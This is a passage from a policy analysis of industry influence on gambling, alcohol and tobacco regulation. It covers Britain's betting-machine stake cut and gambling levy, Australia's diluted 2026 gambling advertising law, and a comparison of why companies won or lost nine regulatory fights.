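Industry lobbying may have contributed to the postponement. The Week's *Why the Government has delayed FOBTs crackdown* cites a Guardian report that an unpublished study commissioned by bookmakers had influenced the decision. But the Treasury had its own reason to prefer October, because it taxed the machines and would lose revenue as soon as people lost less money on them. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a six-month postponement that MPs reversed is not capture. The years from 2003 to 2018 are a better candidate for capture, although ministers in those years could point to a real shortage of evidence.

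The rebels had advantages that opponents of the Irish deferral lacked. Ministers had already publicly accepted that the limit was necessary, a minister had resigned over it, and backbenchers could amend the budget legislation. The limit took effect on 1 April 2019, according to Sharecast's *William Hill to close 700 betting shops; 4,500 jobs at risk*.

### How many shops closed

Both sides had spent years producing forecasts of what a lower limit would do to betting shops.

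| Year | Who used the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Association of British Bookmakers (ABB) | Up to 7,900 shops at risk |
| 2014 | Campaign for Fairer Gambling | 700 to 1,200 shops would close |
| 2018 | ABB | Up to 4,500 shops would close, with 21,000 jobs lost |
| 2018 | William Hill, for its own shops | About 900 could become loss-making |

The first two forecasts appear in SBC News' *ABB hits back at ‘misleading’ accusations* (2014) and the third in the Association of British Bookmakers' *ABB reaction to the change in the timing of FOBT stake reduction*. The bookmakers relied on work they had commissioned from the accountants KPMG. According to an MP's speech on Parallel Parliament, just under half of the shops "at risk of closure" would still have made a profit of up to £20,000 a year, and KPMG expected those shops to become less profitable but stay open. A chain might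 still choose to close a shop that earns so little, though the shop would not be losing money.

The ABB also had opponents within the gambling industry. The trade body for amusement arcades, whose machines compete with those in betting shops, commissioned its own forecast from the Centre for Economics and Business Research. Betting shops' potential losses in this forecast were up to 47% lower than in an earlier estimate. SBC News' *ABB dismisses latest FOBT report as being “flawed”* (2018) reports that the bookmakers rejected the forecast.

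After the limit began, William Hill announced that it would close 700 shops, putting about 4,500 of its 12,500 British jobs at risk. The owner of Ladbrokes and Coral said 900 of its shops were at risk. Racing Post's *Belt-tightening looks inevitable for racing following William Hill decision* concluded that bookmakers had not been "crying wolf", though the damage was smaller than they had predicted.

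Britain had 8,406 betting shops at the end of September 2018, about six months before the limit, according to Racing Post's *More pain expected as betting shop numbers fall again*. The Gambling Commission counted 5,782 in the third quarter of 2025. The number fell by 2,624, or 31%, in seven years, which is well short of 4,500 even if the limit caused the whole fall.

The limit almost certainly did not cause all of the closures. Bookmakers had closed 151 shops in the six months before the first count, though some of those closures may have anticipated the limit. At that rate, about 2,100 would have closed by September 2025 without any new rule. The pandemic also shut shops for months, and customers were moving online. But the two chains linked up to 1,600 closures to the limit in their announcements, more than the campaigners had forecast for the whole industry. The limit probably closed more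 shops than the campaigners had forecast, but far fewer than the ABB had forecast.

Job losses are harder to check. The ABB's forecast assumed about 4.7 jobs per shop, and at that ratio 2,624 closures would mean roughly 12,000 jobs lost from all causes. Some of the money people no longer lost on the machines would also have supported jobs elsewhere. The gambling industry as a whole kept growing. Excluding lotteries, it took £11.5 billion from customers in the year to March 2024, which was 13.5% more than in the last year before lockdown, according to the Gambling Commission, without adjusting for inflation.

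Bookmakers used the jobs argument again in 2025, when a think tank proposed higher gambling taxes. Betfred warned that taxes on that scale would close all 1,300 of its shops, with the loss of 7,000 jobs, according to STV News' *Industry warns proposed gambling tax rises would cost up to 40,000 jobs*. The government then raised the duty on online gaming from 21% to 40% from April 2026 but left the duty on betting machines unchanged, so nobody can test that forecast.

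### Donations for research and treatment

While ministers were asking for evidence on the machines, the main British funder of gambling research was the Responsible Gambling Trust (later GambleAware), a charity that depended on money from gambling companies. The companies' licences required them to contribute to research, prevention and treatment but did not fix an amount. GambleAware asked for 0.1% of gross gambling yield, which is what a company keeps after paying out winnings. A company that kept £500 million a year would have been asked for £500,000 but could have given much less without breaking the rules.

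The 2005 Act gave ministers the power to impose a compulsory levy, but they did not use it for 20 years. In 2017 DCMS warned that it would consider a levy if voluntary funding did not improve, but the following year it chose to strengthen the voluntary system. In 2019 five of the largest companies promised to raise their contributions to 1% of yield by 2023. Tobacco companies had also used voluntary agreements to delay binding rules in Britain, but the gambling companies' promise did bring in much more money.

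The first effect of this system was on which questions researchers asked. After the 2013 review, the trust commissioned a large programme of research on betting machines. The main question was whether researchers could use machine data to identify harmful play and limit it without affecting harmless play. This was useful to study, and bookmakers handed over data that outsiders could not otherwise have seen. But a study designed to find a minority of players to target is unlikely to show whether a £2 limit for everyone would work better. For part of that period, the trust's chairman, Neil Goulden, also chaired the ABB.

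Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, and two colleagues interviewed gambling researchers, policymakers and people in the industry for *Fair Game* (2013). They described a small field that depended on industry support, in which research on individual problem gamblers was easier to fund than research on products or companies. Companies also held most of the data on how people gamble and could decide who saw it, so researchers who wanted access had a reason not to offend them. The interviews are good evidence of how researchers saw these pressures, but they cannot show how much the pressures changed published findings.

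Rintoul, McLaren and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of the literature in *‘Playing to extinction’*. They argue that the focus on individual causes has helped the industry to block effective measures, though most of their examples come from Australia.

The strongest quantitative evidence for the defence is a 2019 paper by Robert Ladouceur and colleagues, which compared studies of measures to promote responsible gambling. It found no significant link between who had funded a study and the study characteristics it measured. Some of the researchers on the paper had received industry money themselves. The more important limit is that the paper covered only responsible gambling measures, so it could not detect whether industry money steers researchers towards that subject and away from stake limits or advertising. Barnes and Bero could detect the effect of tobacco money because the reviews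 they compared had all answered the same question about passive smoking.

Defenders also had a practical case, because the National Health Service (NHS) offered very little treatment for gambling addiction for most of this period, and charities funded by GambleAware helped thousands of people a year. GambleAware said it made its decisions independently of its donors. But in 2022 NHS England announced it would stop accepting GambleAware's funding for its clinics, partly because patients were uncomfortable with where the money came from.

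### What companies told the House of Lords

Gambling companies defended their role in research before a House of Lords inquiry into the industry in 2019 and 2020. Bhuptani and colleagues compared their written evidence with what alcohol companies had told an inquiry into licensing law three years earlier. Industry bodies sent more than a quarter of all submissions to the gambling inquiry, more than any other group, and about an eighth of those to the alcohol inquiry.

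The researchers read the submissions repeatedly, attached descriptive codes to passages and grouped the codes into themes. One researcher led the coding, and two others checked whether it was plausible. The themes fell into two groups.

| How companies described the problem | How companies described the solution |
|---|---|
| Most customers drink or gamble responsibly | The industry already acts responsibly |
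| Critics overstate the evidence of harm | Help should be local or aimed at people at risk |
| Someone else is to blame | The problem is too complex for general rules |
| The industry can help to solve it | General rules would harm consumers, companies and the economy |

The arguments supported one another. If only a few people suffer harm, helping them looks sensible and a rule for everyone looks excessive. Companies also blamed their competitors. Pubs pointed to supermarkets, where nobody supervises the drinking, and casinos and betting shops pointed to online operators. These divisions can help a government because a rule that hurts one part of an industry may win support from another, as the arcades' forecast showed in 2018.

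Gambling companies criticised the research more than alcohol companies did. They complained about small samples and old statistics, and the arcades' trade body thought "middle class academic thinking" dominated the field. The complaint about old data was fair, since the last dedicated national gambling survey was from 2010. But the companies had played a large part in funding the research they were criticising, and many opposed the compulsory levy that would have paid for more. They argued that a levy would reduce their incentive to support research, education and treatment. One casino, the Hippodrome, said that industry participation gave researchers better access to customers and their data.

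Bhuptani and colleagues acknowledge that submissions cannot show a company's motives or whether the submissions changed policy. The study also did not compare them with submissions from charities or academics, which presumably repeat one another's arguments too. Two of the researchers worked for the Institute of Alcohol Studies, which supports stricter alcohol policy.

### The compulsory levy

In 2023 the government committed to a statutory levy, a charge that the law requires companies to pay to fund research, prevention or enforcement, and in this case also treatment. Parliament approved the regulations in early 2025. Since 6 April 2025 online operators have paid 1.1% of their yield, and betting shops and casinos 0.5%. Arcades, bingo halls and lotteries pay less, down to 0.1%. An online company with a yield of £500 million now owes £5.5 million a year.

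The government expected to raise about £100 million a year. That fits the size of the market. Online casinos, betting and bingo took £2.0 billion from customers between July and September 2025, or about £8 billion at an annual rate, and 1.1% of that is £88 million. The Gambling Commission collects the money, and the government divides it:

- 50% goes to treatment, which the NHS in England and the Scottish and Welsh governments commission;
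- 30% goes to prevention, led in England by the health department's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities;
- 20% goes to research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation, the national body that funds science.

In a 2023 survey of 12,271 British adults, 74.2% favoured making gambling companies pay a levy, and 75.6% wanted government health policy protected from the industry's influence (Reed, Buss and colleagues, 2025, *Public opinion on policy interventions for regulating four unhealthy commodity industries*). The anti-smoking charity ASH commissioned the survey, and the levy question mentioned that the money would reduce harm, which probably raised support for the levy.

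GambleAware announced in 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026, when public bodies were due to take over its work. Charities that relied on it had to apply to new funders, and some feared a gap in services. Treatment programmes can change hands within a year, but new research takes longer, so 2026 is too early to judge whether the levy has changed what researchers study.

The levy removes some of the industry's actual influence, as well as the appearance of it. Companies can no longer decide how much to give, or threaten to give less, so a public funder can pay for a study of stake limits without worrying about next year's donations. Researchers funded by the levy have no reason to court the industry, as the planners of the MACH15 alcohol trial did.

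Companies can still fund academics directly and lobby ministers over the levy's rates. The levy also raises less when gamblers lose less, so a policy that cut gambling sharply would cut the budget for research and treatment. That gives public bodies a smaller version of the Treasury's problem with the betting machines. But treatment would presumably cost less if fewer people needed it, and the Treasury could make up any remaining shortfall.

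Access to data may be the industry's most important remaining channel of influence. The case for a £2 limit depended on records of individual sessions, which only the operators could supply. They are also the only source of records for almost everything people now do on gambling websites. A levy pays for researchers but doesn't give them those records. Unless the regulator requires companies to provide them, independent scientists with public funding will still need the industry's permission to study its customers.

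## Gambling advertising in Australia, 2023–2026

In 2023 an Australian parliamentary committee unanimously recommended ending advertisements for online gambling within three years. The law that parliament passed in August 2026 restricts them instead. Television networks and sports leagues share the revenue from this advertising, so Australian bookmakers had more reliable allies than British bookmakers had when ministers cut the maximum stake on betting machines. The British bookmakers could not count on the rest of the gambling industry, because arcades stood to gain from the cut.

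### The earlier defeat over poker machines

Australians lost more than A$32 billion on legal gambling in 2023–24, or about A$1,521 per adult, the highest losses per head in the world, according to the Australian Government (2026). Much of this money is lost on poker machines in pubs and clubs. After the 2010 election, Julia Gillard's Labor government had no majority, and it promised to introduce mandatory pre-commitment in return for the support of an independent MP, Andrew Wilkie. Players would have had to set a limit on their losses before they started, and the system would have enforced it. Clubs, many of which depend on income from the machines, campaigned against the plan in Labor electorates and called it un-Australian. Gillard abandoned it in January 2012.

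According to *Power and Other Commercial Determinants of Health* (de Lacy-Vawdon, Vandenberg and Livingstone, 2023), the industry succeeded by mobilising money and staff, controlling the terms of the debate and staying close to government. But Gillard also needed Wilkie less after November 2011, when an opposition MP became Speaker, which gave Labor an extra vote.

*Submission on the Gambling Reform Bill 2026* (Sathanapally and Griffiths, 2026), written for the Grattan Institute, a think tank, still recommends pre-commitment, with maximum limits set by government. According to the submission, many people choose an unrealistically high limit, such as A$1 million a day, when there is no maximum.

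### What the Murphy committee recommended

The Labor MP Peta Murphy chaired the inquiry into online gambling, which received 161 submissions and held 13 public hearings. Its report, *You Win Some, You Lose More*, came out on 28 June 2023. It made 31 recommendations and had the support of every committee member, from government, opposition and crossbench. Murphy died of cancer that December.

The committee proposed to ban advertising for online gambling in four phases:

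1. Advertisements on social media and other online platforms would end, along with all inducements, such as bonus bets for new customers.
2. Advertisements and talk of odds would disappear from sports broadcasts and the hour on either side, and logos from stadiums and players' uniforms.
3. Broadcasters would carry no such advertisements between 6am and 10pm.
4. By the end of the third year all remaining advertising and sponsorship would stop, except on dedicated racing channels.

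The press often described this as a ban on all gambling advertising, but Rowe and Fujak point out in *Will the government's online gambling advertising legislation ever eventuate?* that the committee's terms of reference covered only online gambling.

In her foreword, on the Parliament of Australia's website, Murphy wrote that partial bans "do not work". She mainly cited the increase in gambling advertisements on television after the government restricted them during live sport in 2018. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because bookmakers were expanding quickly and might have bought more airtime anyway, but it does show that the total did not fall after the restriction. Sathanapally and Griffiths add that when Australia banned tobacco advertising on radio and television in the 1970s, cigarette companies moved to print, billboards and sponsorship.

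### Industries that share the revenue

Gambling companies spent A$162 million on free-to-air television advertising between May 2022 and April 2023. Some of this money reaches the sports leagues, because networks use their advertising income to buy the rights to show sport. Betting companies also pay the leagues sponsorship and fees. In 2023 the Australian Football League (AFL) had revenue of A$1.06 billion and the National Rugby League (NRL) A$701 million, so both could survive without betting advertisements, but they had good reason to defend them. Murphy described the big leagues and broadcasters as "largely in lockstep" with their gambling partners during the inquiry.

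Allies like these have political influence that a bookmaker lacks, because far more voters care about their football team than about a betting company, and a league can warn that a ban would cost junior clubs money. Rowe and Fujak also think governments feared a public campaign if private negotiations went badly. The clubs had already run such a campaign in 2011.

De Lacy-Vawdon and colleagues studied how this kind of influence works by interviewing people with experience of the Australian food, alcohol or gambling industries. They invited 64 people and interviewed 20 between January and March 2021, for 30 to 60 minutes each. The 20 included politicians, political staff, regulators, lobbyists, industry representatives, journalists and researchers. One researcher coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

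All 20 participants described lobbying or similar contact between industry and government. Industry representatives and some people from politics played down its influence, while researchers, journalists and regulators thought it powerful. Some participants described legal threats against politicians, journalists and would-be whistle-blowers, particularly from gambling companies. De Lacy-Vawdon and colleagues noted that these industries have close ties to media companies, advertising agencies and others whose interests usually match theirs.

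The interviews took place before the Murphy inquiry began, so they cannot explain what happened to its report. Only nine of the 20 interviewees knew the gambling industry. A gambling industry body refused to take part and complained to the researchers' faculty about bias. The researchers acknowledge that they stopped while interviews were still producing new themes. They argue that companies would not spend so much on lobbying if it had no effect, but companies sometimes waste money or lobby because they are afraid to be the only ones who don't.

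### Three years of private meetings

Much of what outsiders know about the government's deliberations comes from freedom-of-information requests by Rex Patrick, a former senator who campaigns for transparency. Patrick and Dorling report that the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, and her office held 66 consultations on the Murphy report between late June and 11 December 2023, and that Rowland attended 15 of them. She met Murphy and reform advocates, but most of the consultation was with industry. Meta, Google, the Seven and Nine networks and others took part in these private consultations after not engaging with Murphy's public inquiry. Rowland's office released almost nothing of what they said, and withheld nearly all of the NRL's submission.

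According to Patrick (2024), in *Revealed*, the government asked groups in 2024 to sign non-disclosure agreements before it would consult them. Tim Costello, of the Alliance for Gambling Reform, refused. After the press reported this in August, ministerial advisers met him without a signed agreement.

Senate documents from that October cover how the prime minister's office handled requests for meetings. David Pocock's *PM's open door policy for gambling laid bare*, a statement by the independent senator who obtained them, describes how the NRL secured a meeting with Anthony Albanese within five days of asking. When the bookmaker Sportsbet asked to visit, an adviser replied within 24 hours. Albanese did not meet a campaigner who had suffered gambling harm, although he told parliament that month that he had recently met Costello.

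Anika Wells took over as minister in May 2025. The Department of Infrastructure's *MO 26-018*, an extract from her diary, lists seven meetings up to mid-August with people interested in gambling reform. Five were with leagues or broadcasters, one was with the Alliance for Gambling Reform and one was with Rod Glover, Murphy's widower. No bookmaker appears on the list, but the extract is incomplete. Michael West Media's *Gambling advertising reform in 2026?* (2026) cites other released papers showing that Wells also met the broadcasters WIN and Foxtel on 25 June. They also show that officials had drafted a 32-page response to the Murphy report by November 2024, which the government refused to release.

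The records show who got meetings and how quickly, but they contain much less about what anyone asked for. A minister who intends to regulate an industry also has to talk to it.

### How the ban became partial

Rowe and Fujak, drawing on what journalists had learned in private briefings, describe a government compromise by September 2024 that would have kept the complete ban online but only capped advertisements on television. That month Responsible Wagering Australia, the bookmakers' trade body, wrote to Albanese objecting to the online ban. The government put no bill to parliament before the 2025 election, and Rowland blamed the complexity of the reform and the need for more consultation. In November 2024 the government had passed a ban on social media for children under 16 in eight days.

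Albanese announced a package on 2 April 2026. The formal response followed on 12 May, the day of the federal budget, when most political journalists were occupied with the budget. It "notes" all 31 recommendations without accepting or rejecting any. Kate Chaney, an independent MP who had sat on the committee, put the wait for the response at 1,051 days in her statement *Government burying response to Murphy report* (2026). In the government's defence, budget day was the first sitting day after the April announcement, according to SBS's *Albanese under fire over 'cowardly' response to gambling reforms*.

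The law is weaker than the leaked compromise on each point where the two can be compared.

| | Committee, 2023 | Leaked plan, 2024 | Law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | None after three years | Two an hour per channel before 10pm | Three an hour per channel from 5am to 8.30pm |
| Around live sport | None within an hour of the broadcast, then none at all | None within an hour of the event | None from 15 minutes before to 5 minutes after, between 5am and 8.30pm |
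| Online | None | None | Only to logged-in adults who have not opted out |

Labor lacked a Senate majority and needed the support of either the opposition Coalition or the Greens and independents. It chose the Coalition. *Gambling reform deal expected to pass Senate as parties review debate* (Rintoul) describes negotiations that also covered disability spending and a disputed budget measure. The government accepted 16 opposition amendments, and the bill passed the lower house 103 to 14 on 18 August (Pandey, *David Pocock accuses Labor of claiming victory for doing the 'bare minimum'*). Pat Conaghan, the Murphy inquiry's former deputy chair, was one of two Coalition MPs who voted against it because they thought it did not go far enough. Susan Templeman, the Labor MP who took over the committee after Murphy's death, supported the bill, though she had hoped parliament would pass one that went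 further (Templeman, 2026). The Senate passed the bill on 19 August.

The amendments mostly tightened the bill, moving the morning start from 6am to 5am and extending the blackout before a match from five minutes to 15. The Greens wanted a stronger law, and Labor already had a large majority in the lower house, so the need for Senate votes doesn't explain why the ban was partial.

### What the law does and leaves out

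The restrictions start on 1 January 2027. Apart from the limits in the table, the Australian Government lists these main measures:

- no betting advertisements in sports venues or on players' and officials' uniforms;
- no athletes, celebrities or influencers in betting advertisements, and no broadcast promotion of odds;
- no betting advertisements on radio during school drop-off and pick-up;
- a central register where people can opt out of betting advertisements online;
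- a ban on online keno, a fast lottery-style game, and new powers to block payments to illegal operators.

Existing sponsorship deals may continue, and one lasts until 2031. The government has allowed 12 months to build the opt-out register. BetStop, the national register for people who want to bar themselves from betting, took four years from legislation to launch, but Wells says officials now know how to build one. She told reporters it would be "a great outcome" if platforms found the opt-out rules so difficult that they stopped showing gambling advertisements altogether. That could bring the online rule close to the ban the committee wanted.

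Inducements remain legal, but companies may not market them directly to people in their first 14 days as customers, to those who left BetStop in the past three months, or to customers identified as at risk. Andrew Wallace, the other Coalition MP who voted against the bill, objected that betting companies would be judging their own customers. Wells answered that she and the regulator would set the warning signs, such as repeated or failed deposits. Companies will still have to apply those signs to their own records, and the at-risk threshold has not been set, so lobbyists can still contest it.

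The law omits the national regulator that the committee proposed, along with its proposals for a legal duty of care towards customers and a requirement that companies share anonymised customer data with researchers. As a result, the Northern Territory, which licenses 52 bookmakers, remains the regulator for most of the country in practice (Monash Lens, *All sides of politics backed ambitious gambling reforms*).

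### The case for a partial ban

Ministers argued that a total ban could drive people to illegal offshore sites, which offer no protections and pay no Australian tax. The government expects that market to reach A$5 billion by 2029. The worry is reasonable, since advertising is one way customers learn which bookmakers are licensed, but there is little evidence that stricter rules push people offshore. Vines reports in *You Win Some, You Lose More report on online gambling harm*, a parliamentary library guide, that when the committee asked Sportsbet to support a similar claim about consumer protections, the company supplied three sources. The British betting industry's trade body had funded two of them, and Sportsbet had commissioned the third, a survey. Officials called the claim "a pretty long bow to draw" and had no evidence that earlier restrictions had caused a spike in illegal gambling.

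The argument about television funding is stronger. Free-to-air networks are already losing advertising to digital platforms, and Rowe and Fujak accept that a ban would be harder for them to absorb than the tobacco ban was in the 1970s. Sathanapally and Griffiths reply that other advertisers would buy the slots for somewhat less. If the networks resold all the slots at 80% of the price, they would lose about A$32 million a year instead of A$162 million. The committee had also proposed the three-year phase-in to give broadcasters and leagues time to find other income.

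Albanese argued for adult choice. He told parliament that he wanted children to stop associating sport with gambling, but would "let adults have a punt if they want to". Adults could still bet under an advertising ban, so this is an argument for letting companies persuade them to bet. That is defensible for most legal products, but harder to defend for customers who are trying to stop, and an opt-out register requires them to find it and sign up.

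The *Wagering Advertising Reform Impact Analysis Summary* (2026), from the government's own Office of Impact Analysis, put the net benefit of the full ban favoured by the committee above that of the partial package, but warned of the burden on industry. A net benefit should already include industry's costs, so giving the burden extra weight comes close to counting it twice.

On these estimates, either option would have only a small effect on Australian gambling. The partial package would cut spending on betting by A$62.7 million a year, or 0.8%, according to Focus Gaming News' *Australia's gambling ad reforms to cut spending by just 0.8%*. SBC News (2026) puts the cut from a full ban at A$109.5 million, which works out at about 1.4%. Because these are yearly totals, they may not capture the effect on children who have not started betting, which the committee cared about most.

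The television cap may restrict gambling advertising mainly in busy hours. It permits about 46 advertisements per channel between 5am and 8.30pm. Capital-city stations showed 1,381 gambling advertisements a day in 2022–23. If five cities had a dozen commercial channels each, that was about 23 per channel, half the new maximum.

### Delay, dilution or compromise

On the committee's timetable, online gambling advertising would have ended by about June 2026, six months before the first restrictions in the new law begin. Some consultation was necessary, but the government had commissioned the Australian Gambling Research Centre to estimate the benefits of a ban and received its report in July 2024, according to the centre's *Submission to Inquiry into the Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026* (2026). The government then took 21 months to announce a policy.

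Whether the ban was diluted depends on the starting point. Governments often accept only part of what a committee recommends, but the rules on television, live sport and online advertising all became weaker than those in the government's own 2024 plan. Ordinary compromise would explain a law somewhere between the committee's position and the bookmakers', but it explains less well why the government moved further from the committee over 18 months in which, by Rowe and Fujak's account, about 72% of people in one poll wanted to ban online gambling advertisements.

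Lobbying by bookmakers, leagues and broadcasters is the most likely reason, and the case for capture is stronger here than for the American menthol ban. Carpenter and Moss ask for a statement of the public interest that others could test, and the government's own analysis provides one. Policy moved away from it, in the direction the companies wanted. The evidence still lacks a record of what the companies said in those meetings, or of why ministers replaced the online ban with an opt-out. Any capture was also of the weak kind, because the law imposes real costs on all three industries. According to *'Mixed emotions' on gambling reforms* (McCullough, 2026), Glover called the law "a breakthrough of sorts" that would reduce harm, and added that the delay "has had real human consequences".

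## When companies won, when they lost, and why

Australia put cigarettes in plain packs just over two and a half years after announcing the policy. It took more than three years to restrict gambling advertisements, and then did less than its parliamentary committee had recommended. Both industries had money and fought hard, so wealth and effort alone don't explain the difference.

The table lists nine rules from the three industries, from quickest to slowest, followed by the two of them that never took effect. The count of years starts from the first official step, such as a committee's recommendation or a law that allowed the rule. For menthol it starts from the health groups' petition, and for British pack warnings from the voluntary warning of 1971. The figures are differences between calendar years, so they can be off by several months.

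| Rule | Proposed | In force | Years | Outcome | Where it stuck | Main industry argument | What ended the deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cigarette packs, Australia | 2010 | 2012 | 2 | Companies lost | Nowhere | It interferes with trademarks | No deadlock |
| Online gambling advertising ban, Australia | 2023 | 2027 | 4 | Delay and dilution | Government response to the committee | Television and sport would lose income | Deal between Labor and the Coalition |
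| Lower stakes on betting machines, Britain | 2013 | 2019 | 6 | Delay | Repeated government reviews | Shops would close | Ministers' decision, then a revolt by MPs |
| Minimum alcohol price, Scotland | 2012 | 2018 | 6 | Delay | Courts | A tax would harm trade less | Supreme Court ruling |
| Alcohol warning labels, Ireland | 2018 | 2028 (due) | 10 | Delay so far | Ministers' power over the start date | Cost, and a divided EU market | Nothing yet |
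| Compulsory cigarette warnings, Britain | 1971 | 1991 | 20 | Delay | Ministers preferred agreements | Voluntary warnings were enough | Vote by European health ministers |
| Compulsory gambling levy, Britain | 2005 | 2025 | 20 | Delay | Ministers did not use their power | A levy would weaken the incentive to give | Government commitment in 2023 |
| Menthol cigarette ban, US | 2013 | Never | 12, to withdrawal | Defeat | FDA, then the White House | It would create an illegal market | Trump's withdrawal of the rule |
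| One-drink daily limit in official advice, US | 2025 | Never | 1, to publication | Defeat | Final drafting of the guidelines | The study behind it was biased | Guidelines with no number |

The starting years involve some judgement. Counting the menthol ban from the FDA's 2022 proposal would cut its 12 years to three, and counting the gambling levy from 2017, when the culture department warned it might impose one, would cut its 20 years to eight. Nine cases are too few for statistical analysis, but they can show that an explanation is incomplete if the condition it relies on was present both when companies won and when they lost.

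### What helped the companies

The explanation that fits best is that someone in government could postpone the rule without asking a legislature. British ministers had the power to impose a gambling levy for 20 years before they used it. The Irish health minister could move the start date for alcohol labels by signing a regulation, and the White House could hold the menthol cigarette rule without ever rejecting it. Postponing is easy for ministers because they don't have to defend a decision they haven't made.

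A start date fixed by statute helps, but it isn't enough. Lithuania's parliament revoked its alcohol advertising ban shortly before the date in the law, and came close to voting on repeal of the petrol station ban. According to the Australian Government's *Gambling reforms 2026* (2026), most of Australia's new law starts on 1 January 2027, but the opt-out register and the ban on marketing inducements have no fixed date and will start only when preparatory work is complete.

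The number of veto points seems to matter less than what each body can do while it decides. None of the three legal challenges to plain packaging delayed it, because no court or tribunal suspended the law. In the United States, however, Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule* reports that an appeals court upheld the delay of a rule requiring graphic warnings on cigarette packs. The court thought the FDA had probably exceeded its narrow power to adjust existing warnings by creating two new ones. The companies may well be right about the law. In Scotland, ministers promised to wait for the end of the case, although no court had ordered them to.

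Governments depended on companies in all three industries. American alcohol officials needed money from companies for their trial, and British gambling regulators needed data. In tobacco, Gilmore and colleagues note that one British scientific committee had to consult the companies and relied on their research. But bookmakers' records of play provided the best evidence for the £2 stake limit, so industry data can help a regulator that can insist on seeing it.

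The shared-revenue explanation applies mainly to gambling. The British Treasury taxed the betting machines, and Australian broadcasters sold the advertisements. AdNews' *Gambling advertising laws tightened further* (2026) puts gambling companies' advertising at A$187.75 million in 2024, down from A$239 million the year before, with about two-thirds going to free-to-air television. Broadcasters were defending income that had already begun to shrink without a new law. Governments also tax tobacco and alcohol, but there is little evidence that this decided any of the other cases. Scotland's minimum alcohol price left the extra money with shops and producers, but the Scotch Whisky Association still sued.

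Trade threats explain at most one row of the table. Two senior Irish officials told Politico that the government delayed alcohol health labels because it feared American tariffs (Holland, 2025, *Trade bodies welcome Ireland alcohol health warning labels delay*). Insiders quoted in The Irish Times' *Delay on health labelling on alcohol comes amid uncertain trading environment* (2025) also credited "fierce lobbying" by the drinks industry, including at a trade forum convened by the deputy prime minister, Simon Harris. The two accounts are compatible, since the forum gave companies a place to present a health label as a trade problem. Tobacco companies brought a similar challenge against Australia under an investment treaty and lost, though the threat of one may have worked on poorer countries. None of the gambling cases involved a trade threat.

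Elections brought in governments that scrapped tobacco rules in New Zealand and the United States, and fear of losing votes probably stalled the menthol ban before that. Australian gambling is harder to explain this way, because most voters wanted the stronger rule. The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The strongest ever gambling reforms*, thinks support was so broad that a determined government could have overcome the industry's opposition. He suspects that Anthony Albanese simply sees middle-aged men like himself as the typical voter and doesn't want to inconvenience people who enjoy a bet. He calls this speculation, and it is hard to test. But a leader's own opinions can produce the result a company wants, and lobbying records can't distinguish that from the company's influence.

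### What helped governments

Releasing documents did not end any of the deadlocks in the table. Released emails did end the MACH15 alcohol trial within about three months, and the tobacco files helped to produce Article 5.3 and the fraud judgment against cigarette makers. But the Irish and Australian governments did not change course when campaigners obtained letters and diaries, probably because those papers mostly recorded lawful requests and meetings, while the tobacco files and the MACH15 emails exposed deception.

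An outside mandate broke only one deadlock in the table, over British cigarette warnings. Governments can also delay rules to wait for an outside body. The Irish enterprise minister, Peter Burke, said that deferring alcohol labels would give Ireland a chance to work with the European Commission on harmonised rules, according to the Irish news site The Journal. The Commission had already let Ireland's own labels go ahead.

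Final court rulings settled the disputes over minimum alcohol prices in Scotland and plain tobacco packaging in Australia. Governments can also lose, as when the US Supreme Court in 2000 struck down the FDA's first attempt to regulate cigarettes. But a final ruling does end the uncertainty that gives ministers a reason to wait.

The evidence that visible victims make a difference comes mostly from Lithuania, where the death of a young policewoman helped save the petrol station ban. Victims did not have the same effect in Australia, where Albanese did not meet a campaigner who had suffered gambling harm. In the menthol debate, both sides claimed to speak for Black Americans.

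In several of the government victories, the decision also moved to people the companies had less influence over. European health ministers overruled British ones on cigarette warnings, judges decided the Scottish case, and backbench MPs overrode the Treasury on betting machines. The Irish drinks industry used the same method against a health rule by taking it to the ministers for business and trade. The gambling levy is an exception, because ministers eventually used a power their predecessors had ignored.

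### Why majority support was often not enough

The British public mostly supports regulation. In the 2023 survey by Reed and colleagues, 75% wanted health policy protected from tobacco companies and about 70% from alcohol companies, and 88% thought organisations that submit evidence to government should have to declare who funds them. Support depended on who would pay. More than 60% favoured a levy on the alcohol industry, but only 38% favoured raising alcohol prices through tax, although companies can pass a levy on to customers. About 63% supported a complete ban on gambling advertising and 38% a complete ban on alcohol advertising.

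These figures probably overstate how much support would remain in a real campaign. Some of the researchers worked for groups that campaign for such policies, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing that an industry should not influence health policy. People who use a product also support restrictions less. Smokers had 36% lower odds than non-smokers of supporting regular tax rises on tobacco.

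People can also support a rule without changing their vote over it. Suppose 70% of voters favour a rule and 10% oppose it, but only one supporter in 100 would change their vote over it, compared with one opponent in ten. A government that adopted the rule would gain 0.7% of the vote and lose 1%. This is Olson's argument about small groups applied to voters, and it would hold even if companies spent nothing.

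Delay makes the problem worse because supporters may not notice that a law has been postponed. A government has to hold a vote and explain itself to repeal a popular law, but it can postpone the law while still supporting it in principle, as Irish ministers do.

### The objection that campaigners do the same

Public health researchers often say that alcohol and gambling companies follow the tobacco industry's "playbook". *The Corporate Playbook* (Snowdon, 2025), a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, argues that this idea explains very little. Researchers listed the tactics of tobacco companies, found the same tactics in other industries, and concluded that governments should treat those industries like tobacco. But Snowdon points to a review that listed 35 of these studies, none of which compared harmful industries with harmless ones. Makers of medicines and baby formula also lobby,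 form alliances and commission research.

For comparison, Snowdon uses the campaign for England's 2007 ban on smoking in enclosed public places, as staff at ASH described it. ASH built a coalition with medical bodies and trade unions, and commissioned research to rebut a plan to exempt pubs that served no food. It tried to split the hospitality trade from the tobacco industry, and worked with a law firm to threaten employers with claims from their staff. It also pushed to replace the partial ban in Labour's manifesto with a nearly complete one. By Snowdon's count, ASH used five of the six strategies that Savell and colleagues found among tobacco companies, all except financial incentives. He also quotes a 2023 review by tobacco researchers, who acknowledged that every counterstrategy they found among campaigners resembled one or two of the industry's.

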